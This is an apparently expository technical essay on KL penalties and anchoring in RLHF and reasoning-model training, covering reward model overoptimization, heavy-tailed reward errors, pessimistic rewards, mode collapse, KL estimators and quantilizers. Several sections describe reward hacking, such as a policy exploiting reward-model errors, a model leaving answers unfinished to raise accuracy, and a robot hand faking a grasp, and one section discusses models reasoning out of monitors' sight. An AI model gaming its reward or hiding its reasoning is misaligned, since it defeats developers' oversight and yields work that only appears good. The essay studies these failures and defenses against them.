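Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. But the reward model was trained mostly on rankings of the imitators' answers, so it has to extrapolate once reinforcement learning produces answers of a different kind. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the rankings, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write very long answers even when people would prefer short ones.

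Ordinary noise is less harmful. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. If quality falls as the score rises, the errors must have some other structure, as in the length example.

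### Gold reward rises, then falls

To measure this, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is ln(n) − (n−1)/n.

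One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Over the first 100 draws, the gold score peaks at the correct answer, 1.4 nats from the original policy, and then drops while the proxy score keeps climbing. Single questions are erratic, as the last row shows, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is close to

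d · (A − B·d) for best-of-n sampling

d · (A − B·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(A/B − 1). If A were 0.6 and B were 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak 55 nats from the start, at a gain of 1.5 standard deviations. By 403 nats the whole gain would be gone. The shape of the curve around its peak is the same for any A and B, so the formula also shows how much a policy loses by stopping too early or too late:

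| KL divergence, relative to the best value | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| Ten times | −48% |

Holding the policy to half the ideal divergence therefore loses only 5% of the available gain, while letting it drift to ten times the ideal leaves it worse than it started. The first row is the least certain, because Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds very close to the starting point.

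*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score.

### A better reward model justifies a weaker anchor

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, B fell as the proxy reward model grew, so policies could be optimized further against larger reward models before performance declined. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a practical consequence, that cutting the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 improved the policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model but not with smaller ones.

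More human comparisons also help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true quality of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the anchor, trained on M comparisons, can improve on the anchor by at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

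where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, loosening the anchor no longer raises this limit, and the policy risks exploiting errors in the reward model. With p at 1, 600 comparisons justify a divergence of about 7 nats and 300,000 justify about 13. Five hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score did grow very slowly with the data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation and ln M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They didn't train policies by reinforcement learning, which usually diverges much further for the same improvement, so developers can't use 7 or 13 nats as targets for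 PPO.

### Is the penalty better than stopping early?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, it improved only the proxy score. The best attainable gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so using it sacrificed almost no performance if training stopped at the right point.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* later compared several restraints on Qwen 2.5 models and got a different result. The experiment used the best strength for each restraint and stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the preferences and judged the final answers against reference answers.

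| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no restraint | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Every run stopped early, so the 4 to 9 points that the penalty added must come from something other than early stopping. The penalty may have changed the direction in which the policy moved as well as the distance. Different training settings may explain why Gao and colleagues saw no such gain.

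The last row used gradient regularization and no anchor. This method penalizes steep slopes in the reward, which steers the policy toward regions where small changes to the policy hardly affect its score. The reasoning is that a narrow spike in the reward is more likely to be an error than a real improvement. Gradient regularization worked better than the KL penalty at all three sizes, so the penalty's advantage over unrestrained training doesn't show that a policy has to stay near human-like text. The method would not help if the reward model were wrong over a broad, flat region.

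### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty limits how often the policy can produce rare answers, but a rare answer can still dominate the average score if its own score is high enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

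The result depends on the tail of the reward distribution under the anchor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the anchor. One way to construct such a policy is to raise the total probability of all answers scoring above x to c/x. These answers then add at least c to the average reward. As x increases, the policy moves closer to the anchor because it gives these answers less often.

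The table applies this with c = 10 to two invented distributions, a heavy-tailed one where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² and a light-tailed one where it is exp(−x).

| Score x | How often the policy exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

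In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gains ten points of reward for almost no penalty. If the extreme scores behind that gain are errors, the policy's true quality is no better than the anchor's. A stronger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the policy can achieve the same gain with an arbitrarily small divergence from the anchor.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

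They examined two open-source reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models would wrongly score highly. The best input scored about 2 points above average, and its probability under the anchor was about exp(−1,340). Producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely with those models, and a developer can rule it out by capping the reward.

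The favorable theorem probably doesn't apply to real chatbots either, because reward errors are rarely independent of the answer's other qualities. Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell with heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Correcting the reward instead

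*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL limit only narrows the set of policies to search, and that training still maximizes the wrong reward within that set. The alternative is to make the reward model more conservative.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* by training a reward model against its own highest-scoring answers. For each prompt, their method draws 64 answers and picks the one with the highest score. It then lowers the scores of these top answers relative to typical ones, while still requiring the model to predict the human choices in the data, so answers keep high scores only where the human comparisons support them.

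In one experiment, policies with 1 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person, and the imitation policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% wins, 9.2 nats | 7.2% wins, 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% wins, 11.6 nats | 40.8% wins, 114.0 nats |

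The KL penalty raised performance by 33 points with the ordinary reward model and lowered it by 4.8 points with the pessimistic one. Pessimism is also a form of anchoring, so the bottom row shows the effect of adding the KL penalty to a policy that is already anchored. The pessimistic reward model discourages only answers whose high scores lack support, whereas the KL penalty discourages every departure from the imitator.

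However, the two best policies had almost the same win rate. The one trained on the pessimistic reward without a penalty moved 12 times as far from the imitator as the one trained on the ordinary reward with a penalty, but its win rate was only 0.6 points higher. On this task, the distant policies that the penalty excluded did no harm, but they were hardly better than the policies it allowed. The difference was larger on a second task, finishing movie reviews so that they sounded positive, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and ordinary PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8. The true reward in that task was another model's estimate of how positive the review was, which is a much simpler goal than helpfulness.

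### Why the answers become more alike

Besides lowering quality, optimization can make a chatbot's answers less varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this follows from the objective itself, even if training works perfectly. Dividing the formula for the best penalized policy at one answer by the same formula at another gives

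π(x) / π(y) = h(x) / h(y) · exp( ( r(x) − r(y) ) / β )

A small difference in reward can therefore produce a large difference in probability. When β is 0.001, an answer that scores 0.01 higher than an equally common alternative becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the alternative.

Weakening the penalty makes this worse, but when two answers earn the same reward, the penalty's weight β doesn't affect how often the policy uses one relative to the other. If the imitator writes one of them 99 times as often as the other, so does the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. A rare answer has to earn a higher reward than a common one before the policy will use it equally often. The penalty therefore preserves human habits even where they have no advantage.

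GX-Chen and colleagues fix this by raising the reward of good but rare answers just enough to offset their rarity. In their experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, the change made outputs more varied without reducing their quality.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximizing the average reward rather than to the KL penalty, which it says resists the loss. The two explanations are compatible. The penalty preserves some of the imitator's variety, but that variety may include very few of the good answers that people seldom write.

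### Four versions of the same penalty

Some of the measured effects of the KL penalty come from how programmers implement it. No program can add up the divergence over every possible text, so it estimates the divergence from the texts that the policy happens to write. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two common estimates for each token:

K1 = ln( π / h )

K3 = h / π − 1 + ln( π / h )

K1 and K3 both average to the true KL divergence. Suppose the learner chooses between two tokens equally often, while the anchor gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14, but K3 varies much less, which is why many programmers prefer it.

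Training, however, uses the slope of the penalty rather than its value, and an estimate with the right average can have the wrong slope. The slope also depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. For a single token, the algebra gives four different penalties:

| Estimate and placement | What training penalizes on average | Result in training |
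|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | D(π‖h), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | D(π‖h) − D(h‖π) | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | D(h‖π) | Stable, but lower scores |

The third version rewards the policy for a large D(h‖π), so it encourages the policy to drop human behavior, which an anchor is meant to preserve. The fourth version, which GRPO uses, reverses the direction of the divergence.

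With β at 0.05, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with K1 in the reward scored 6% higher on mathematics than one trained with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions outside its training. For a Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. These are relative improvements, and the models were trained on verifiable rewards rather than human preferences, so the sizes may differ for chatbots, though the algebra is the same. A researcher who compares K3 in the loss with no penalty at all is testing a different penalty from the one in the textbook formula, and may blame anchoring for a drop in performance that K1 in the reward would have reduced.

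### What better than human could mean here

A chatbot trained on human approval can write better answers than people typically do, because people can recognize a good answer they wouldn't have written. The KL penalty still allows considerable improvement of this kind. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a policy K nats from the anchor can do about as well as the best of exp(K) answers drawn from the anchor. At 10 nats, that would be the best of about 22,000 human-like answers, if the reward model could identify it.

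None of these experiments shows how much better a chatbot could perform without the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, not with expert writers. Xu and colleagues used human summaries as the standard, but even their best policy lost most comparisons. In most of the other studies, the "true" reward came from a second model, which may make the same mistakes as the proxy.

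Preference scores can also miss abilities that the judges aren't testing. After RLHF, InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at some reading-comprehension and translation tasks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it, without lowering the contractors' ratings, by mixing in updates that raised the probability of GPT-3's original training text. This is also a way of keeping the model close to human writing, and here it protected useful skills.

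The larger problem is that approval depends on what the judges can see. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Similarly, when judges can't follow why an answer is correct, their choices give a reward model no basis for scoring it above a plausible mistake. Removing the KL penalty wouldn't teach the chatbot to give such answers, because the reward doesn't favor them. Testing whether the penalty suppresses them requires a reward that doesn't depend on approval, such as a check of the final answer to a mathematics problem.

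## Reasoning models: weakening or removing the penalty

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it gives an answer. Developers usually train such models on problems where a program can check the result, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the model's code on test cases. This verifiable reward credits a correct answer however unusual the text that led to it. Chatbot developers used the KL penalty mainly because a learned reward model becomes unreliable far from the reference model. Program checks don't have that weakness, so many developers have cut the penalty to a very small value or dropped it.

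### What a check can and can't verify

DeepSeek used both rule-based rewards and a learned reward model in one project. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, while DeepSeek-R1 started from examples of readable reasoning. According to the longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team avoided learned reward models on reasoning problems because large-scale training tends to exploit them. R1-Zero trained on rule-based checks for 10,400 steps. The team did use a reward model for general helpfulness, which no program can check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

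Checks can also be flawed. A final-answer check gives full credit to a correct number reached through faulty reasoning, and DeepSeek left proofs out of its training data because they are hard to check. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training program that cut off answers exceeding a length limit and marked them wrong. In one experiment, the developers ignored the cut-off answers instead. The model's finished answers became more accurate, but it left more and more answers unfinished, and its overall accuracy fell. The developers considered this a form of reward hacking and kept marking unfinished answers wrong in their released models. A KL penalty might have slowed the change, but marking unfinished answers wrong removed the incentive to produce them.

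Long answers also make the penalty more troublesome. Late in training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Suppose an answer diverges from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token, and the penalty is subtracted from the reward at every token, as in PPO. Over 10,000 tokens, the divergence adds up to 200 nats. With β at 0.001, the total penalty is 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a correct answer, and it doubles for an answer twice as long. DeepSeek's researchers warn that subtracting the penalty this way can stop answers from getting longer, and R1-Zero's accuracy rose as its answers lengthened. They used GRPO, which puts the penalty in the loss instead. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found the penalty significantly restricted growth in length.

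### Moving the reference model

Published settings range from a small penalty to none.

| Model or method | Coefficient β | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | 0.0001 | Replaced when progress stalled |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0 | None |
| DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo | 0 | None |

The last row comes from the survey, which also lists two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still improved substantially. Strong results with and without the penalty are weak evidence about its effect, because the projects also differ in their models and data.

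DeepSeek's coefficient suggests a lasting anchor, but the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. These replacements can loosen the anchor a great deal. Under the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by exp( r(a) / β ) and normalizes. If that policy then becomes the anchor, the next round multiplies by the same exponential again. After k rounds, the result is

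π(a) = h(a) · exp( k · r(a) / β ) / Z

which is the policy that a fixed anchor would give with a coefficient of β/k. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps make 26 rounds, so its 0.001 could have been equivalent to about 0.00004. The real loosening was probably smaller, because 400 steps may not be enough to reach the best policy. GRPO's version of the penalty also differs from the one in the formula.

In the move 37 example with β at 0.01, the best policy plays the move 1.5% of the time. With that policy as the new anchor, a second round raises the share to 69%, and a third, with the anchor reset again, raises it to 99.7%. Like RECAP's moving anchor for robots, resetting the anchor each round limits how fast the policy can leave human behavior but not how far it can go.

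### Similar starting points, opposite choices

Two teams began with models from the same family and reached opposite conclusions about the penalty. Both used versions of GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each question, 16 in most of these runs, and makes the better ones more likely. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs variety, which researchers measure as entropy, a quantity that is zero when a policy always makes the same choice and rises as its choices spread out. Entropy often collapses early in training, and improvement then stalls.

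Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept a small penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, partly to prevent this collapse. In their comparison, a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 and a looser limit on raising the probability of unlikely tokens each helped preserve entropy, and they used both. But as training went on, the penalty took up a growing share of the loss and the policy changed less and less. They therefore replaced the reference model whenever results got worse or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a replacement, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. With the replacement, the scores recovered and continued to rise.

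This can't be attributed to the replacement alone, because each time the team also cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and at several of these points it changed the data, the reward or the number of answers per question. The final model was 14.7% better at mathematics and 54.8% better at logic puzzles than the one it started from. Some of the puzzle gain came only from correct formatting, since the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of tag and lost credit even on simple arithmetic.

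Skywork's developers tested the penalty more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β at 0.001, then continued training it both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the policy moved quickly back toward the reference model, and its score on AIME 2024 hardly improved. They set β to zero in every training stage of their released models.

Liu, Diao and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty mainly suits models that have had no supervised training, whereas theirs could already reason well. That doesn't explain Skywork's result, because both teams started from small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The strength of the penalty is a more likely reason. Skywork's coefficient was ten times as large, and its second stage still penalized divergence from the model as it was before the first stage. Skywork also had another way to preserve variety, an entropy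 bonus that applied only when entropy fell below a target. Its runs with and without the penalty both used this bonus, so the penalty had less to contribute.

The entropy bonus doesn't depend on a reference model, so it can keep a policy varied without keeping it close to earlier behavior. But it needs careful control. When Skywork's developers tried fixed bonuses, the smallest didn't stop entropy from collapsing, and the four larger ones eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model.

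The reference models in both experiments had learned from R1's reasoning, so the penalty kept each policy close to another model's behavior. Neither experiment therefore measures the cost of staying close to human behavior.

### A penalty that did nothing in mathematics and helped on phones

Two studies tested similar coefficients on different tasks. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a study of cooperation between models. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate phones and websites from screenshots in *GUI-Libra*. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved within four attempts and the share of tasks a 3-billion-parameter model completed on AndroidWorld, a test with working phone apps.

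| Coefficient β | Mathematics | Phone tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | – | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | – | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 50.2% | – |

In mathematics, the weak penalty made no measurable difference and the strong one lowered the score by more than five points. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, but the models answered the same problems, so the five-point loss is probably more reliable than those errors suggest. On phone tasks, the weak penalty helped and the strongest one removed the benefit. The phone percentages fit a test of about 115 tasks, so the weak penalty's gain is only four tasks. The weak penalty also helped in a larger test of 398 recorded phone steps, where the model chose the right action 55.8% of the time with β at 0.001 and 49.8% without a penalty. Yang and colleagues found similar gains when they began from a model with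 simpler supervised training. On recorded website steps, however, the first-attempt score was about a point higher without the penalty.

On phones, training reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty, even though the unpenalized models got worse on the tests.

The two rewards are verifiable in different senses. A mathematics check accepts any route to the right answer. GUI-Libra's reward gives credit only when an action matches the one in a recorded session. If the recorded user tapped a search box, a model that taps the magnifying glass beside it gets no credit, even if both open the same search. A match is good evidence that an action is right, but the reward can't reliably identify wrong actions.

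Yang and colleagues derive a bound that shows how this can mislead training. If every failed task contains at least one invalid action, then

chance of success ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

Here H is the maximum number of steps, M is the average chance of choosing the recorded action, and η is the chance of choosing a different action that also works. C measures how much more often the policy reaches some screen than the recorded sessions did, and it is never below 1.

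In a hypothetical ten-step task with C at 1, M at 0.90 and η at 0.05, the bound guarantees success at least half the time. If training raises M to 0.93 but cuts η to 0.01 because the reward gives no credit for valid alternatives, the training score rises while the guarantee falls to 40%. If the policy also reaches some screens 1.5 times as often as the recorded sessions did, the guarantee falls to 10%. At the accuracy GUI-Libra achieved, the bound would usually guarantee nothing. It explains how the two scores can separate but doesn't predict by how much.

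A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward unfamiliar screens and preserves some of the supervised model's variety. Without the penalty, entropy fell sharply, and the model got 58.0% of recorded phone steps right within four attempts, compared with 65.8% with β at 0.001. Across saved versions of the models, scores on recorded steps also correlated more strongly with success in working apps when the penalty was used (0.89, compared with 0.63 without it).

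The formula for the best penalized policy can't explain these effects. If one action earns 0.2 more reward than another, then with a coefficient of 0.001 the best policy still multiplies their relative odds by exp(200). Such a weak penalty hardly changes which policy is best, so it must help mainly by changing the path training takes.

Even without the penalty, GUI-Libra's model was still tied to recorded behavior, because it was rewarded only for copying the recorded action. The penalty offset some of the harm from that narrow target. Yang and colleagues also tried reducing the influence of mismatches directly, most strongly where the model seldom chose the recorded action. For a 4-billion-parameter model that already had a KL penalty, this raised success on AndroidWorld from 39.1% to 42.6%. The method is sensitive to its settings, but it addresses the flaw in the reward without holding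 every action closer to the reference model.

### The cost of readable reasoning

A reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to write reasoning that people can follow. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Jiao and colleagues cite a report by the ARC Prize Foundation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planned in its own algebraic shorthand while solving puzzle games. They also cite evidence that some of the gains from training with such rewards come from the tokens where the model departs furthest from its earlier behavior. Making the reasoning more readable could therefore remove some of the skill.

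Developers have a safety reason to accept some loss of performance, because they monitor models partly by reading the models' reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee and that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

DeepSeek made R1 more readable in two ways. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained it on thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning. People and another language model had rewritten these examples from R1-Zero's reasoning, so the human influence was mainly on style. During reinforcement learning, the team added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. A chain of thought with 10% of its words in another language lost 0.1 of this reward, equivalent to a ten-point drop in the chance of a correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1*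 reports that the language-consistency reward caused only "a slight degradation" in performance.

Results from different stages of training give a rough idea of the combined loss in performance. All figures are percentages. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and IF-Eval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after reasoning training | Final R1 |
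|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The 19-point gap on AIME between the first two columns overstates the performance loss, because R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning at that stage. In the third column, which is a fairer comparison, R1 was 4 points behind R1-Zero on AIME, 14 behind on CNMO and 5 behind on GPQA, but 13.5 points ahead on programming. The final model passed R1-Zero on AIME but remained behind on CNMO and GPQA. The stages also differ in training data and length, so none of these gaps measures the effect of readability alone. Still, the results suggest that the performance loss depends heavily on the subject, and that a more human style can come with better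 results in some subjects.

The language reward penalizes only one kind of departure from human writing, whereas a KL penalty discourages all of them. Reasoning written in a single language can still be hard to follow, and it may not show how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek's researchers warn that the conversational style they designed for R1 may lead people to trust the model too much.

### Training with a weaker partner

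Jiao and colleagues tested another way to keep reasoning understandable, called tandem training. Two copies of the same model write each solution together, with a coin flip deciding which copy writes each token. Training updates one copy, the senior, using a score for the final answer and only on the tokens it wrote. The other copy, the junior, stays frozen. The senior therefore gets a higher reward when it writes reasoning that the junior can continue successfully.

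The program has to flip the coin often. If the copies switched only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep control by never ending a sentence. Mathematical formulas can also run for a long time without a new word, so the program flips the coin again after about 32 tokens.

After training, Jiao and colleagues tested each senior alone and then alternating with the junior after each step of reasoning. They also measured how improbable the senior's text was under the junior's predictions, in nats per token. The first two columns give the share of problems solved within four attempts.

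| Training | Alone | With the junior | Performance kept | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

The frozen junior model was also the reference for the KL penalty, so the last three rows compare ways of keeping the senior compatible with the same partner. The strong penalty made the senior's text the most predictable, but the senior solved fewer problems both alone and with the junior. Tandem training kept almost all of the performance under handoff, and the 0.7-point loss when the senior worked alone is well within the margin of error.

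The KL penalty applies to every departure from the junior's usual output, whether or not the junior could handle it, while tandem training discourages a departure only if it makes a correct joint answer less likely. The senior trained with ordinary GRPO added headings, bold labels and dividing lines, while the tandem-trained senior used more phrases that link one step to the next, such as "This gives".

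Writing with two models roughly halves the speed of generation, but tandem training reached its best version in fewer steps, so it took only 9.4 hours compared with 7.8 for GRPO. The junior is also a language model rather than a person. Jiao and colleagues point out that successful handoffs don't prove that the junior understands the senior's reasoning, since it may be correcting mistakes or partly solving the problem by itself. They would like to use juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but no good stand-ins exist yet for general language tasks. The experiment also used a small model and limited answers to 3,000 tokens during training, so it is uncertain whether the result would hold for the much longer reasoning of leading models.

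No method that shapes written reasoning can make a model write down everything it works out. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage when a model first learns from large amounts of text. A penalty or a tandem partner during reinforcement learning may keep the written reasoning readable while the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

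### Does human text set a ceiling?

Guo and colleagues argue that training a model to reproduce human reasoning caps its performance at the level of the examples and prevents it from finding better, less human methods. They add that written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that help a model reason. Results from R1-Zero, which was trained without worked solutions to imitate, support part of this argument. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's.

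But R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. R1-Zero's success shows that a model can do without human solutions in this later stage of training, but not what a model would achieve without human text.

Mathematical results from autumn 2026 are strong evidence against a low ceiling. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier noted in an article that month that many researchers had expected it to be 2.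 OpenAI's language models, like others, first learn to predict mostly human text, and this did not prevent them from solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

A KL penalty can suppress an original result even when every step in it is one a person might write. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and at each step a human-like model would choose the right one half the time. The model would write the whole proof with a probability of one in 2^1000, so a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of 693 nats from the model. If this proof earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the best policy under the usual KL penalty favors the proof only when the penalty coefficient β is below 1/693, or about 0.0014. The published coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 would allow it, but the 0.05 that some chatbot developers have used would not.

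This calculation shows only which policy is best. Training still has to find the proof, and making many attempts and checking intermediate results can make that more likely.

The mathematical results don't rule out that training on human text limits performance. No comparable system has learned mathematics without it, so nobody knows whether such a system would find better methods or fail to make any progress. Credit for the Navier–Stokes method is also disputed, which makes it harder to judge how far the agents went beyond human ideas. In *Scaling Up RL*, the policy barely improved on some harder puzzles, even with a tiny penalty and a moving reference model. Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute this to skills or background knowledge missing from the starting model and suggest that more training examples could help, so the model may have had too little to imitate.

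OpenAI has not published whether it trained the models behind its proofs with a KL penalty, what coefficient it used, or how often it replaced the reference model. The proofs are therefore evidence about starting from human text, but not about whether staying close to a reference model during reinforcement learning would have prevented the models from finding these proofs.

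## What safety the anchor buys: quantilizers and pessimistic imitators

Designers accept lower performance from an anchored policy partly to protect against a reward that is wrong in ways they didn't foresee. In the traffic and insulin simulators, an anchor prevented the worst failures, but success in a few experiments doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere. Several researchers have tried to prove limits on the harm an anchored system can do. Those limits depend on how the anchor constrains the policy and on whether the anchor is real human behavior or a network's imitation of it.

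### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's 2015 summary of the work, *New paper*, describes it as a compromise between a human and a program that maximizes its estimated reward. The quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their estimated value and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability of human actions. It then picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as a person would.

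The limit on harm takes two lines to prove. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by q and drops the rest, so for every action

π(a) ≤ h(a) / q

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative and which the designers may know nothing about. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ h(a) c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from human decisions. If human decisions do $10 of unforeseen damage on average, the decisions of a quantilizer with q = 1% do at most $1,000 on average. This bound holds even for the heavy-tailed errors that can defeat a KL penalty, as long as the average damage from human decisions is finite.

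No policy that guarantees expected harm of at most 1/q times the human average has a higher expected value than the quantilizer. If designers know only the average harm that people cause, all of it could come from the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. The guarantee therefore holds only if the policy raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, and the quantilizer raises the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by exactly that factor.

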